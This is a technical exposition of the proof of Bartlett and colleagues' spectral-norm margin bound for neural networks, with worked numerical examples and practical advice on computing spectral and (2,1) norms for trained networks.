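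Yang argues that the proof largely determined which norms Bartlett and colleagues used. The step from covers to Rademacher complexity uses Euclidean distance, so the spectral norm enters when errors pass through later layers. The norm of the features must then grow by at most the same spectral factor at each layer, which suggests q = 2. Taking s = 1 removes the explicit dependence on width. Other norms might suit trained networks better, but they would require a different way of tracking the error from one layer to the next.

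## Stacking the layers and bounding the test error

Lemma 3.2 covers the outputs of one layer on fixed inputs, but only the first layer of a network has fixed inputs. Bartlett and colleagues handle the later layers by induction. A standard calculation then turns the resulting cover of the whole network into a bound on the test error.

### How errors pass through the layers

Let $G_i$ be the feature matrix at layer $i$, with one row per training example, so that $G_0=X$ and $G_i=\sigma_i(G_{i-1}A_i^\top)$. The class contains every network whose weight matrices satisfy $\|A_i\|_\sigma\le s_i$ and $\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}\le b_i$, where $s_i$ and $b_i$ are fixed in advance. As the earlier weights vary, $G_{i-1}$ takes infinitely many values. Each value would need its own cover, so the induction replaces these values with a finite list.

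We start with a cover of all possible products $XA_1^\top$ at scale $\varepsilon_1$. Applying $\sigma_1$ to its points gives a finite list of approximate feature matrices for layer 1. For each matrix $\widehat G_1$ on the list, we build a cover of the products $\widehat G_1A_2^\top$ at scale $\varepsilon_2$. We then apply $\sigma_2$ to the points of all these covers, which gives a longer finite list for layer 2. The same step works for every later layer.

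Now take a particular network, and suppose that $\widehat G_{i-1}$ approximates its features at layer i − 1. Let $P_i$ be the cover point nearest to $\widehat G_{i-1}A_i^\top$, and set $\widehat G_i=\sigma_i(P_i)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\|G_i-\widehat G_i\|_F&\le\rho_i\,\|G_{i-1}A_i^\top-P_i\|_F\\
&\le\rho_i\,\|(G_{i-1}-\widehat G_{i-1})A_i^\top\|_F+\rho_i\,\|\widehat G_{i-1}A_i^\top-P_i\|_F\\
&\le\rho_i\,\|A_i\|_\sigma\,\|G_{i-1}-\widehat G_{i-1}\|_F+\rho_i\,\varepsilon_i.
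\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearity, the second the triangle inequality, and the third the fact that $A_i$ stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm. Each layer therefore multiplies the incoming error by at most $\rho_is_i$ and adds $\rho_i\varepsilon_i$. Over all L layers,

$$\|G_L-\widehat G_L\|_F\le\sum_{i=1}^L\varepsilon_i\,\rho_i\prod_{j>i}\rho_js_j.$$

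In a three-layer ReLU network with every $s_i=2$ and every $\varepsilon_i=0.1$, the three layers contribute 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the final error, a total of 0.7. For each layer to contribute 0.1, the scales $\varepsilon_i$ would have to be 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Early layers need finer covers because every later spectral norm multiplies their errors.

The sizes of the covers multiply, so their logarithms add. If the first cover has 1,000 points and each second-layer cover has at most 2,000, the list for layer 2 has at most 2 million entries. By Lemma A.7 of the 2017 paper, the log covering number of the whole network is at most the sum, over layers, of the largest log covering number that the layer can have for any permitted choice of earlier weights.

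This argument requires every approximate feature matrix to come from a network in the class, since otherwise the norm limits would not control its size. Lemma 3.2 uses only the (2,1) limit, so some of its cover points may violate the spectral limit. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) fixes the same problem with a general argument that loses a factor of 2 in ε. This loss is avoidable in the fully connected case because the matrices that satisfy both limits form a convex set. One can therefore move each cover point to the nearest permitted product, as in the single-layer proof, without changing the scale or adding points.

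### Where the average survives and the worst case enters

The products $\widehat G_{i-1}A_i^\top$ and $\widehat G_{i-1}(A_i-M_i)^\top$ differ by a fixed matrix, and shifting a set leaves its covering number unchanged. Lemma 3.2 therefore applies to layer i with $b_i$ as the norm limit, and this is the only step at which the reference matrices matter. Adding up the layers gives equation A.3 of the paper:

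$$\ln\mathcal N\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^L\;\sup_{A_1,\dots,A_{i-1}}\frac{b_i^2\,\|G_{i-1}\|_F^2}{\varepsilon_i^2}\,\ln(2W^2).$$

The equation omits the rounding up in Lemma 3.2. Restoring it at most doubles the right-hand side, because a single point covers the layer whenever the fraction is 1 or less.

The quantity $\|G_{i-1}\|_F^2$ is n times the mean squared feature length at layer i − 1. At this point in the proof, then, the average over examples holds at every layer, not only at the input. The next step, equation A.4, removes the hidden features from the formula:

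$$\|G_{i-1}\|_F\;\le\;\|X\|_F\prod_{j<i}\rho_j\|A_j\|_\sigma\;\le\;\|X\|_F\prod_{j<i}\rho_js_j.$$

It follows by applying $\|G_j\|_F\le\rho_j\|A_j\|_\sigma\|G_{j-1}\|_F$ repeatedly, which relies on each nonlinearity sending zero to zero. (The paper prints the length of the longest column on the left of A.4, but the lines before it bound the whole Frobenius norm, which is what A.3 needs.)

Equation A.4 averages over examples, since $\|X\|_F$ is the root-mean-square input norm times $\sqrt n$. But it takes the worst case over weights, because it assumes that every earlier layer stretches the entire feature matrix by its full spectral norm. Suppose nine ReLU layers each have spectral norm 2 but stretch the training features by a factor of only 1.2. If the inputs have root-mean-square norm 1, the features entering layer 10 have a root-mean-square norm of about 5.2, while A.4 allows for 512. The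 log covering number scales with the square of this norm, so the estimate for layer 10 is nearly 10,000 times larger than it would be using the network's actual features.

Stopping at A.3 and inserting the trained network's measured feature norms would not be valid, because the supremum is over the whole class and the cover has to work for every network in it, including those with much larger feature norms. For some classes, A.4 is no looser than A.3. This happens when the inputs are non-negative, such as pixel intensities, the ReLU layers are as wide as the input, and the limits $b_j$ are loose enough to admit the matrices $A_j=s_jI$. The network built from these matrices stretches every example by exactly $\prod_js_j$, so the supremum in A.3 equals the right-hand side of A.4. To do better, a proof has to exclude such networks from the class, not just bound their features more carefully.

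Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, restate the induction for arbitrary compositions of functions. Their Lemma 4.1 assumes that the features at each layer have bounded length and that the rest of the network, from that layer to the loss, has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Spectral norms are one way to obtain both bounds, which can then grow exponentially with depth. A.4 bounds the features entering layer i, and the error recursion gives the Lipschitz constant of the layers after it. The restatement is weaker in one respect, because it requires a limit on the feature length of every example, whereas A.3 uses the mean square.

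### Dividing the error between the layers

The scales $\varepsilon_i$ are still free. To reach a total error of ε, give layer i a share $\alpha_i$ of it, with the shares adding up to 1. The error recursion then requires

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,\varepsilon}{\rho_i\prod_{j>i}\rho_js_j}.$$

Substituting this and A.4 into A.3 brings together the spectral norms of the layers before i, from the feature norm, and those of the layers after i, from the error recursion. Only $s_i$ is missing from the product, because the proof covers layer i by its (2,1) norm instead. Writing the product over all layers and dividing by $s_i$ gives, with $c_i=b_i/s_i$,

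$$\ln\mathcal N\;\le\;\frac{\|X\|_F^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\rho_j^2s_j^2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{c_i^2}{\alpha_i^2}.$$

It remains to minimise $\sum_ic_i^2/\alpha_i^2$ subject to $\sum_i\alpha_i=1$. At the minimum, moving a little of the error budget from one layer to another must make no difference, so the derivative $-2c_i^2/\alpha_i^3$ is the same for every layer. Hence $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $c_i^{2/3}$. With $S=\sum_jc_j^{2/3}$, the best share is $\alpha_i=c_i^{2/3}/S$, and the sum becomes

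$$\sum_i\frac{c_i^2S^2}{c_i^{4/3}}=S^2\sum_ic_i^{2/3}=S^3.$$

The sum is a convex function of the shares, so this is the minimum. For two layers with $c_1=1$ and $c_2=8$, S is 1 + 4 = 5, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, and the sum is 25 + 100 = 125. Equal shares would give 4 × (1 + 64) = 260.

The result is Theorem 3.3 of Bartlett and colleagues. For every ε > 0, the outputs on X of all networks in the class satisfy

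$$\ln\mathcal N\;\le\;\frac{\|X\|_F^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\rho_j^2s_j^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

If the limits equal the network's actual norms, the product of the last two factors is the square of the spectral complexity $R_{\mathcal A}$. The exponents in its definition, 2/3 inside the sum and 3/2 outside, come entirely from dividing the allowed error among the layers in this way.

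### From the cover to a bound on the test error

The margin guarantee needs the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, not of the scores. The loss is $2/\gamma$-Lipschitz in the scores, so a cover of the scores at scale ε becomes a cover of the losses at scale $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. The log covering number of the losses at scale ε is then at most $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, where

$$K=\frac{2\,\|X\|_F}{\gamma}\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}\;\Big(\prod_j\rho_js_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

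The simplest way to proceed is to use one cover at one scale, as in the inequality given earlier with the definition of covering numbers. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so a vector of n losses has length at most $\sqrt n$, and

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_\gamma)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}.$$

The best choice of ε makes the right-hand side about $2.38\sqrt{K/n}$. For a fixed root-mean-square input norm, $K$ grows like $\sqrt n$, so this bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ in the linear case.

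Dudley's entropy integral recovers the faster rate, up to a logarithm, by using covers at many scales. It approximates each loss vector first by a point of a very coarse cover, then by a point of a cover twice as fine, and so on. Each correction from one cover to the next is a short vector, of length at most three times the finer scale, whereas the one-scale argument treats every cover point as a vector of length $\sqrt n$. A finer cover has more points but shorter corrections. When the log covering number is $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, these two effects cancel exactly, and every halving of the scale adds at most $6K/n$ to the Rademacher complexity. The total is therefore $K/n$ times a number of scales that grows only logarithmically. In the version that Bartlett and colleagues prove, one picks a finest scale α, anywhere between 0 and $\sqrt n$, and obtains

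$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_\gamma)\;\le\;\frac{12K}{n}\int_\alpha^{\sqrt n}\frac{d\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+\frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt n}\;=\;\frac{12K}{n}\ln\frac{\sqrt n}{\alpha}+\frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt n}.$$

They choose $\alpha=1/n$, which makes the logarithm equal to $\tfrac32\ln n$. This leads to Lemma A.8. For norm limits, a margin γ and a data limit $B\ge\|X\|_F$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the class has a test error of at most

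$$\widehat R_\gamma+\frac8n+\frac{72\,B\ln(2W)\ln n}{\gamma n}\Big(\prod_i\rho_is_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The constant 72 is the product of 2 from the margin guarantee, 12 from Dudley's integral, 2 from the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and 3/2 from the choice of α. (The last term should contain $\ln(2/\delta)$, for the reason given earlier.)

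Several of these factors are larger than they need to be. The proof produces $\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}$, which the lemma replaces with the simpler but larger $\ln(2W)$. For a width of 1,000, these are 3.8 and 7.6, so the replacement alone doubles the main term. The choice of α has a larger effect, and the paper notes that $\alpha=3K/\sqrt n$ is optimal. The table gives $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_\gamma)$, the amount added to the test-error bound, for the two choices of α and for the one-scale method. The second row has 100 times as many examples as the first, with everything else unchanged.

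| n | K/n | Dudley, α = 1/n | Dudley, best α | One cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 1.95 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In the first row, whether the bound is vacuous depends on α, and the crude one-scale method gives the tightest of the three bounds. Dudley's integral with the best α gives a tighter bound only once the added term falls below about 0.13. Calculating both is worthwhile for anyone who wants a number for a real network and not just a rate in n.

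### Reading the norms off after training

Lemma A.8 requires the limits to be fixed in advance, but a network's norms are not known until training ends. Choosing the limits afterwards would break the guarantee, which holds with probability $1-\delta$ only for a class that does not depend on the sample. Lemma A.9 solves this with a union bound, applying Lemma A.8 to every member of an infinite grid of limits and dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them.

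The grid has limits of $k_i/L$ on the (2,1) norm and $l_i/L$ on the spectral norm of layer i, where $k_i$ and $l_i$ are whole numbers. It also has whole-number limits on $\|X\|_F$ and margin values that halve at each step. A limit with index k receives a fraction $1/(k(k+1))$ of the failure probability, and these fractions add up to 1 over all k. The margin values receive 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All the guarantees then hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so one can use the smallest grid cell that contains the trained network.

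Rounding up to the grid has a price. In Lemma A.9 the constant is 144 instead of 72, $1/L$ is added to every norm, and $\|X\|_F$ becomes $1+\|X\|_F$. The confidence term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac9{2n}}\,\Big(\ln\tfrac1\delta+\ln\tfrac{2n}\gamma+2\ln(2+\|X\|_F)+2\sum_i\ln\big(2+L\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}\big)+2\sum_i\ln\big(2+L\|A_i\|_\sigma\big)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Consider ten layers, each with spectral norm 1 and (2,1) distance 10 from its reference, with n = 50,000, inputs of root-mean-square norm 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.01. The confidence term rises from 0.02 in Lemma A.8 to 0.12, mostly because of the two sums over layers. The main term becomes about 4.8 times as large. The new constant accounts for a factor of 2, and most of the rest is the factor $(1+1/10)^9\approx2.36$ from adding 1/10 to nine spectral norms. The $\widetilde O$ notation in Theorem 1.1 hides both increases.

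*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) describes the same technique for any bound that depends on a single complexity measure, using a grid on which the measure doubles at each step. The 2017 class has 2L norm limits, so its grid needs a separate scale for each norm in each layer.

### What depth does to the bound

Suppose that each of the L layers is a ReLU layer with spectral norm s and (2,1) distance 10s. Then $R_{\mathcal A}=10\,L^{3/2}s^L$.

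| L | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 112 | 849 | 3,580 |
| 10 | 316 | 18,000 | 324,000 |
| 20 | 894 | 3.0 million | 938 million |

The exponential factor $s^L$ dominates once $s$ is noticeably above 1. The bound depends on $R_{\mathcal A}/\gamma$, and rescaling the weights changes $R_{\mathcal A}$ and the margins by the same factor, so a large $s^L$ does not by itself make the bound worse. The bound gets worse when the margins grow more slowly with depth than the product of the spectral norms, which happens when the features do not point in the directions that the next layer stretches most.

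The factor $L^{3/2}$ comes from dividing the permitted error among the layers and adding their log covering numbers. If the $L$ layers are equal, each is allowed $1/L$ of the total error, which multiplies its log covering number by $L^2$. The sum over all $L$ layers therefore grows like $L^3$, and the Rademacher complexity depends on the square root of this sum, which grows like $L^{3/2}$. The triangle inequality accounts for a factor of $L^{1/2}$, because it adds the errors of different layers as if they all pointed the same way. If the errors were always perpendicular, their squares would add instead, the shares $\alpha_i$ would have to satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_i^2=1$, and the overall factor would be $L$.

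With zero reference matrices, each ratio is at least 1, so this factor is always present even though the formula in Theorem 1.1 has no separate depth term. Golowich and colleagues point out that the bound therefore becomes trivial once the depth reaches the order of $n^{1/3}$, even if the product of the input norm and all the spectral norms stays constant.

With the printed constants the limit is far stricter. No margin can exceed $\sqrt2$ times the length of the score vector, which in turn is at most the spectral product times the length of the input. A large γ therefore makes the ramp loss large, and a small γ makes the complexity term large. Combining the two shows that, with zero references, Lemma A.8 is vacuous for every network unless

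$$\sqrt{2n}>72\,L^{3/2}\ln(2W)\ln n.$$

For a width of 1,000, this requires about 480 million examples with two layers and 96 billion with ten. Most of that comes from loose constants. Using one cover at the best scale lowers the minimum to about 120,000 examples for two layers and 15 million for ten. Both calculations assume the most favourable weights, where each layer has a single active output unit and the ratio is 1. In the one-cover calculation, a ratio of 10 in every layer multiplies the minimum by 100.

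For some networks the factor $L^{3/2}$ is entirely an artefact of the proof. Golowich and colleagues consider ReLU networks with one unit per layer, so every matrix after the first is a single number. At any depth, such a network computes either zero or the same function as a single ReLU unit, so the complexity of the class depends on the product of the norms but not on $L$. Every ratio is 1 here, but the 2017 bound still grows like $L^{3/2}$. They also convert the 2017 bound into one with no explicit depth factor, but its rate in $n$ slows from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/8}$ if they control the Frobenius norms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the converted bound is smaller only when $L$ exceeds $n^{1/4}$, which is about 15 layers for 50,000 examples.

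Nonzero reference matrices $M_i$ can lower the correction below $L^{3/2}$, but they do not change the spectral product, because the error recursion and equation A.4 both use $A_i$ itself rather than its distance from $M_i$.

### Whether a proof can do without covering numbers

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether one can prove Theorem 1.1 "solely via Rademacher complexity". They used covers because a cover treats the vector of k class scores as a whole, while earlier proofs bounded the Rademacher complexity of each score separately, which introduced a factor of $\sqrt k$.

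The main alternative is layer peeling, which, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is the primary way to calculate the Rademacher complexity of multi-layer networks. It removes the last layer from the supremum, multiplies by that layer's norm, and repeats. Each removal of a ReLU also costs a factor of 2, so older versions of the argument contained $2^L$. Golowich and colleagues apply the same steps inside an exponential function and take the logarithm at the end, which turns $2^L$ into a term proportional to L and, after tuning, to $\sqrt L$. For real-valued networks whose nonlinearities act separately on each unit and scale like the ReLU, they obtain

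$$\mathrm{Rad}_S\le\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}\Big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\Big)\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_F,$$

where the Frobenius norms stand for limits set in advance. The proof contains no cover and keeps the average over examples, but it needs Frobenius norms. Its central step finds the worst layer for given random signs, and under a limit on the Frobenius norm that layer puts all its weight into one unit, which reduces the problem to a single unit. A limit on the spectral norm allows many units to be large at once, so the reduction fails.

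Neither result implies the other. For ten layers that are all 10 × 10 identity matrices, each Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{10}$. The peeling bound multiplies the product of these norms by the depth factor, which gives about 472,000, while the 2017 bound has $R_{\mathcal A}=316$ with the reference matrices set to zero. If each layer instead has one active unit and spectral norm 1, the factor is 4.7 in the peeling bound and 31.6 in the 2017 bound.

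A second route does keep the spectral norms. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, bounds the complexity of a composition of functions, using normally distributed numbers in place of random signs. Let Y be the set of feature matrices that the earlier layers can produce, and F the set of maps that the next layer can apply to them. Writing g for the Gaussian complexity, the rule is

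$$g(F(Y))\;\le\;C_1\,\mathrm{Lip}(F)\,g(Y)+C_2\,\mathrm{diam}(Y)\,Q(F,Y)+g(F(y_0)).$$

Here Lip(F) is the largest Lipschitz constant of any map in F, diam(Y) is the greatest distance between two members of Y, and Q measures how well the maps in F can match noise relative to the distance between their inputs. The point $y_0$ is any fixed member of Y, and choosing $y_0 = 0$ makes the last term vanish for networks without biases.

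Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, apply the rule layer by layer to networks of width at most h and rank at most r. For inputs of length at most R, their Gaussian complexity is of order

$$C_1^L\,\Big(\prod_i\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\,R\,L\,r\sqrt{\frac hn}.$$

A more detailed version replaces R with $\|X\|_F/\sqrt n$, so this method can also average over the examples. It still takes the worst case over weights, because the bound on diam(Y) contains $\|X\|_F$ times the product of the earlier spectral norms, as in A.4. That bound also contains an unnecessary factor of $\sqrt{2r}$, because two feature matrices each have norm at most $\|X\|_F$ times the spectral product, so the distance between them is at most twice that. Removing this factor changes r to $\sqrt r$ in the final bound. The 2017 bound scales like $\sqrt{L^3rh/n}$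 on the same class, so the improved chain-rule bound would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt L$ if it did not also contain $C_1^L$.

That exception is currently decisive. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, trace $C_1$ to general theorems on random processes and estimate that it is at least 11. Ten layers would then give a factor of at least $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that the exponential factor is an artefact of the proof, and they cite as a precedent the factor $2^L$ in early peeling bounds, which later work removed.

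*A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (2023) extends Maurer's rule from Gaussian variables to random signs, so there is now a suitable tool for a proof purely in terms of Rademacher complexity. *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (2019) partly removes the multiclass obstacle. It bounds the complexity of a loss applied to a vector of scores using only the Rademacher complexities of the separate scores, but its proof uses covering numbers.

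None of these results recovers Theorem 1.1 in full, with its spectral product, its (2,1) correction and no exponential constant, so they leave the question from 2017 open. Ledent and colleagues observe that later norm-based bounds have mostly used covers rather than peeling, and they use covers in their own bounds for networks with low-rank weights.

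## Calculating the bound for a trained network

Lemmas A.8 and A.9 give explicit constants, so a trained network's norms and margins are enough to calculate the bounds. Lemma A.9 applies to any trained network. Lemma A.8 gives a smaller bound but requires norm limits chosen in advance. Training can enforce such limits. In experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, Ledent and colleagues held the spectral norm of every weight matrix at 1.

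### Before training

The reference matrices $M_i$ must not depend on the training examples. Zero, the identity, the random initial weights and weights from earlier training on an independent data set all qualify, but weights saved after the first epoch on the same data do not. Comparing two permitted choices and keeping the smaller bound requires calculating each bound with failure probability $\delta/2$.

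The sample size n is the number of independent examples. Mirrored or shifted copies of an image may help training, but they do not increase n. The margins and $\|X\|_F$ should be calculated from the original images only.

### Biases, normalisation and pooling

The theorem's networks have no biases, but a constant extra feature can carry them. Append a number c > 0 to every input and replace each layer $x\mapsto Ax+b$ by

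$$\begin{pmatrix}A&b/c\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\c\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}Ax+b\\c\end{pmatrix}.$$

A ReLU leaves the positive constant $c$ unchanged, so the next layer can use it again. The last layer does not need the bottom row. In the other layers, a 1 in the bottom right corner of $M_i$ cancels that row in the (2,1) distance, but the row still makes the spectral norm at least 1.

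The value of c affects the result and must also be chosen before training. Suppose one output unit has weights (3, 4) and bias 12, and the inputs have root-mean-square norm 10. With c = 1, the weights have length 13 and the inputs 10.05, so the product is 131. With c = 5, the lengths are 5.55 and 11.2, and the product is 62.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit using a mean and a standard deviation. After training these are fixed, so the step is linear apart from a constant and can be merged into the layer before it. Merging multiplies each unit's incoming weights by its learned gain divided by its standard deviation, and adjusts the bias to match. If the weights are (0.3, 0.4), the gain is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the merged weights are (3, 4), with norm 5 instead of 0.5. The norms of the unmerged weights are meaningless, because the normalisation undoes almost any rescaling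 of those weights. Bartlett and colleagues avoided the problem by switching batch normalisation off.

Layer normalisation calculates a new mean and standard deviation for every example, so it does not merge with a weight matrix and has to count as part of the nonlinearity $\sigma_i$. Its Lipschitz constant can reach $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the small number the software adds to the variance. For the common value $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, that is a factor of up to 316 per layer.

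The theorem requires each nonlinearity to send zero to zero. The sigmoid sends zero to 1/2, so one must subtract 1/2 from its output and add it back through the next layer's biases. Max-pooling with overlapping groups has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt m$ if each feature belongs to at most $m$ groups. For example, a 3 × 3 window that moves one pixel at a time gives $m = 9$ and $\rho_i = 3$.

A standard residual network, in which a skip connection passes over several layers, does not have the chain form the theorem requires. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* extends the covering argument to such networks by adding a rule for sums of functions.

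### Spectral norms

For a dense layer with up to a few thousand units, a singular value decomposition of the weight matrix A gives the spectral norm directly. Power iteration needs less computation for larger layers, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the algorithm. It starts with a random unit vector v. Each iteration divides Av by its length to get u, then divides $A^\top u$ by its length to get a new v. As the iterations continue, $u^\top Av$ approaches the spectral norm.

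For the earlier example matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the first three estimates from v = (1, 0) are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, and the true value is $\sqrt{45}\approx6.7082$. The estimates approach it from below because the matrix stretches no unit vector by more than its spectral norm, so stopping too early makes the bound too small. *Fantastic Four* (2019) describes training methods that run one round per weight update and reuse the previous vectors. That may be enough to control norms during training, but the final calculation should run until the estimate stops changing.

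Convolutional layers need more care because they apply the same small filters at every position of an image, while the theorem's $A_i$ is the matrix of the whole map from input image to output image. A common shortcut is to flatten the filters into a matrix with one row per filter and take the spectral norm of that matrix. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) points out that the flattened matrix has far fewer singular values than the convolution itself.

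A 3 × 3 filter whose entries are all 1 flattens to a row of nine ones, which has spectral norm 3. But convolving a uniform image with this filter multiplies every pixel away from the border by nine, so the convolution's spectral norm is close to 9 for a large image.

For k × k filters, the whole map's norm is at most k times the flattened norm, because each pixel appears in at most $k^2$ patches and the patches' squared lengths therefore sum to at most $k^2$ times the image's squared length. The whole map's norm is at least the flattened norm if at least one filter position lies entirely inside the image. In a network with five layers of 3 × 3 filters, using the flattened norm could therefore make the spectral product too small by a factor of up to $3^5=243$. The two norms are equal if the patches do not overlap.

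Power iteration is one of several ways to compute the correct norm of a convolutional layer. It repeatedly applies the convolution and then its transpose, so it avoids building the large matrix and works with any padding or stride. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

If a convolution wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest singular value of any of these matrices is the convolution's exact spectral norm. With 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image, this takes 4,096 transforms and 1,024 decompositions of 64 × 64 matrices.

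Most networks pad the image with zeros instead. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proves that the maximum over all frequencies is then an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm. A 32 × 32 grid of frequencies may miss that maximum, but for 3 × 3 filters the wrap-around calculation on a 34 × 34 image still gives a valid upper bound, because the extra zeros keep opposite edges apart.

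*Fantastic Four* gives a faster upper bound. It flattens the filters in four different ways, takes the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiplies it by k. In its experiments, the bound was within 1.5 times the exact norm for every layer except the first. The bound is exact for the wrap-around version of the all-ones filter, but it gives 3 instead of 1 for a filter that copies the central pixel. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) improves on this bound, and the computation it needs does not depend on the image size. An upper bound is safer for a guarantee than an estimate that may be too small, even if the bound is slightly too large.

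### The (2,1) norms

The bound uses the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the output units' weight vectors, calculated after subtracting the reference matrix. These vectors are the rows of a dense layer's weight matrix in PyTorch and the columns in Keras, which stores the transpose. Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of absolute entries instead for the plots in their 2017 paper, but they report that switching norms made a negligible difference to their experiments.

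In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a separate output unit at every position. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* identifies a weakness of the 2017 bound, which counts each filter as many times as the layer applies it. With 64 filters of Euclidean norm 1 on a 32 × 32 image, the (2,1) norm is 64 × 1,024 = 65,536, ignoring the border.

*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* proves a version of Lemma 3.2 that uses a norm of the filters themselves. This norm is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors at each of the nine positions in each filter. If the weights are spread evenly over the positions, the total is 64 × 9 × 1/3 = 192, which is 341 times smaller. Using 192 in Lemma A.8 would be a mistake because that lemma concerns the full matrix.

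### Choosing the margin

Once the norms are known, the complexity term is C/γ for some number C, and the best γ minimises the sum of this term and the training loss. Suppose C = 0.5 and 5%, 10% and 30% of training margins are at most 1, 2 and 4, respectively. For γ = 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425, so γ = 2 is the best of the three. Replacing these fractions with the average ramp loss never makes the bound larger.

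Lemma A.9 lets one choose any γ after training. With Lemma A.8, one can instead list ten candidate values of γ before training and give each a tenth of the failure probability δ. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, this raises the confidence term only from 0.020 to 0.024.

### A worked case

In this example, a three-layer ReLU network with a maximum width of 1,000 is trained on 60,000 examples with a root-mean-square norm of 10. Each layer has spectral norm 2 and (2,1) distance 20 from its reference matrix, and γ = 10. These norms are also assumed to be the limits fixed in advance, so Lemma A.8 applies. Its complexity term is the product of seven factors.

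| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square input norm divided by γ√n | 0.00408 | 0.00408 |
| Product of spectral norms, 2³ | 8 | 0.0327 |
| (2,1) distance divided by spectral norm | 10 | 0.327 |
| Depth factor, $3^{3/2}$ | 5.20 | 1.70 |
| ln(2W) | 7.60 | 12.9 |
| ln n | 11.0 | 142 |
| Constant | 72 | 10,200 |

The bound on the test error is therefore the sum of the training loss, a complexity term of about 10,200, 8/n = 0.0001 and a confidence term of 0.02, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the limits had not been fixed in advance, Lemma A.9 would apply instead, raising the complexity term to about 28,300 and the confidence term to 0.07.

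The norms, the margin and the sample size contribute a factor of only 1.70 to this result. The constant and the logarithms multiply that 1.70 by about 6,000. Only the first factor contains an average over the data.

The bound exceeds 1 for every γ. By the earlier limit on margins, the average positive margin is at most $\sqrt2\times8\times10\approx113$, so the average ramp loss is at least 1 − 113/γ. The complexity term adds about 102,000/γ, which is more than the 113/γ subtracted.

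If the root-mean-square input norm, the weight norms and γ stay the same as $n$ grows, the complexity term falls in proportion to $\ln n/\sqrt n$ and drops below 1 at about 52 trillion examples. Covering the network at one well-chosen scale, as in the previous section, reduces the number needed to about 5 billion.

The example's (2,1) norm of 20 is also unusually favourable if the reference matrices are zero. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with independent normal entries and spectral norm 2 has rows of length about 1, so its (2,1) norm is about 1,000. A distance of 20 is more plausible if the reference matrices are the initial weights.

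Published values can be just as large. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden units to distinguish cats from dogs in 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. It reports a value of 12,557 for a norm-based bound that it attributes to Bartlett and co-authors.

### Common errors

Training the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with random labels and running the same code on the result tests for several mistakes at once. The true test error is then 90%, so a valid bound must be at least 0.9, except with probability δ. A smaller value almost certainly means there is a mistake in the calculation.

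The most common way to get a small value for the bound is to drop the constants and logarithms, which is easy to do with Theorem 1.1 because $\widetilde O$ hides them. If γ were 50 in the worked case, the remaining factors would give 0.34, which looks like a useful guarantee, but Lemma A.8, which includes the constants and logarithms, would give about 2,000. Any numerical value calculated from a formula containing $\widetilde O$ has left these terms out. Some later bounds can't be calculated in full because they depend on unknown universal constants, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) lists several of them.

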